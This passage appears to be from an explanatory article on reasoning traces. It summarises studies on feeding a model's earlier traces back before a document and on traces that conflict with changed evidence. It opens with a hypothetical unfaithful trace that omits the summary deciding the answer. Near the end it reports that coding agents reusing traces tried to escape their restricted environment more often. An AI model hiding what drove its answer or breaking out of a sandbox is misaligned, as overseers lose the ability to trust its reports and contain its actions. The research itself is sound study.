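A trace may be incomplete even when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model could list 40 failed tests, notice that the annual summary gives 41, and answer 41 without mentioning the summary. The model would have needed the list to count the failures, but the trace would omit what decided its answer.

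### Traces placed before the document

Researchers can also study what a trace contains by giving it back to the model. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) had models reread a long document with their earlier traces in the prompt, to find out whether it matters if the traces come before or after the document.

Handing a reasoning trace back to the model could matter because a token influences only the tokens after it, so what a model works out after reading a document can't change how it already processed the document.

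Imagine four crates and a long list of instructions, each of which swaps the contents of two crates or tips one crate into another. The question is where a ball that starts in crate B ends up. Someone who knows this from the start has to remember only the ball's current crate, one of four, which takes 2 bits. Someone who learns the starting crate only after the last instruction must have kept track of all four possible starts. Their final positions can form 4⁴ = 256 combinations, which takes 8 bits. If the position itself takes b bits, the worst case for the second person is

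b × 2^b bits.

With b = 10, that is 10,240 bits instead of 10. Real tasks are rarely this bad, and a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Zou and Tang use the result as motivation rather than to predict scores.

In their experiment, a model answers each question five times, and the researchers keep the first 50,000 characters of each trace. They then put the five traces before or after the document, always with the question at the end, and the model reasons and answers again. The main tests were GraphWalks, with about 256,000 tokens of links between nodes, and MRCR, with eight near-identical items. Putting the traces before the document gave a better score than putting them after it in 26 of 27 comparisons across three models.

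The largest gains came from a GraphWalks task that asks for every node that links to a given one. GLM-5.2 gave exactly the right set 66.4% of the time at first, 83.2% with the traces after the document, and 100% with the traces before it. Zou and Tang tried further arrangements with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, on this task and on one that asks for the nodes at a certain distance:

| What the model received before the final question | Nodes that link to a given one | Nodes at a given distance |
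| --- | --- | --- |
| Document | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| Question, document | 53.0% | 33.4% |
| Document, question, document | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Its five earlier answers, document | 45.4% | 35.4% |
| Traces from other problems, document | 14.2% | 22.4% |
| Its five traces, without the document | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| Document, its five traces | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Its five traces, document | 81.8% | 58.8% |

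The traces contain information about the specific problem. Traces from other problems made the model perform worse, and its own traces helped it more than its own answers did. With its traces but without the document, the model still did better than on its first attempt.

When the traces came after the document, the model did no better than with the traces alone. It seems to have relied on its earlier traces and got little from the document. When the traces came first, it did better than picking the best of its five original answers each time, which would have given 50.0% on both tasks. Rereading the document must therefore have helped, perhaps by filling gaps in the traces or correcting them.

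Part of the benefit may come from seeing the question before the document, since a trace reveals the question. Putting just the question before the document raised the first score from 29.2% to 53.0%. Zou and Tang didn't test putting the question before the document and the traces after it, which would show how much the position of the traces adds.

On questions about a long novel, it hardly mattered whether the traces came before or after the text. DeepSeek's score rose from 60% to 71% with the traces after the novel and to 73% with them before it. With 20 questions and five attempts at each, that difference is two answers out of 100. The other two models showed the same pattern.

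None of this requires the traces to be faithful, because a list of nodes helps the second reading if the nodes are right, however the model found them. A reused trace can also carry over unwanted behavior. When Zou and Tang tested the method on coding agents, the agents tried to break out of their restricted environment more often than usual.

### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Zou and Tang kept the document the same for both readings. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) changed the evidence after the model had written its trace, so that it had to follow either the trace or the new evidence. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two of the collections behind LoongRL's training data, and made a second version of each question's supporting paragraphs with a different answer. In one example, the two versions give different birthplaces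 for Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a trace from one version and was given the other version when it had to answer.

It answered in one of two ways. In *continuation*, the researchers put the trace in the model's own thinking block, after the evidence, and closed the block so that the model had to answer at once. In a *separate call*, they sent a new request with thinking switched off, which contained the question, the trace and then the evidence. The table gives the results for HotpotQA. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the trace added when it agreed with the evidence:

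| Model | Follows evidence, continuation | Follows evidence, separate call | Trace adds, continuation | Trace adds, separate call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |

When the trace's outdated conclusion conflicted with the evidence, the models usually repeated the conclusion in continuation but usually followed the evidence in a separate call. Removing the trace doesn't reveal this difference, because it hurts the answers about equally in both arrangements. That test can show that an answer needs the trace, but not whether the model would follow a correct document over a wrong line in the trace.

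For Gemma and Qwen, most of the difference between separate calls and continuation came from the order of the material. Separate calls lost 60–91% of their advantage when they listed the evidence first and the trace last. For gpt-oss-20b, the instructions and whether the trace was in the thinking block mattered more than order. Adding irrelevant paragraphs to the MuSiQue questions also reduced how often gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in separate calls, from 62.1% to 41.3%.

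Most of a trace's value was in its last line, which alone gave two Qwen3 models accuracy within two points of what the whole trace gave. When Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in Qwen3 traces with the title of an irrelevant paragraph and left all the evidence in place, between 40% and 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on model size. A misread line in a search trace may do similar damage even when the right text is still in the context window.

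Removing irrelevant paragraphs helps more before the model writes its trace than after. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of questions correctly when irrelevant paragraphs were present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed after it finished the trace, and 47.0% when they were removed before it started.

These experiments used much less text than a long-document search. The MuSiQue texts were at most 12,000 characters, and Qwen3-14B's traces in the conflict test averaged 68 tokens. When a trace has hundreds of lines, the answer may depend less on the last line, although a running total would give that line a similar role.

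Li and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-14B could correct an outdated trace. They told it to check the trace against the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. The model still followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. But it wrote only about nine tokens after the stored trace, too few for a written check. When it could write new reasoning, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the current evidence in 86.6% of conflicts and wrote about twice as much text in total.
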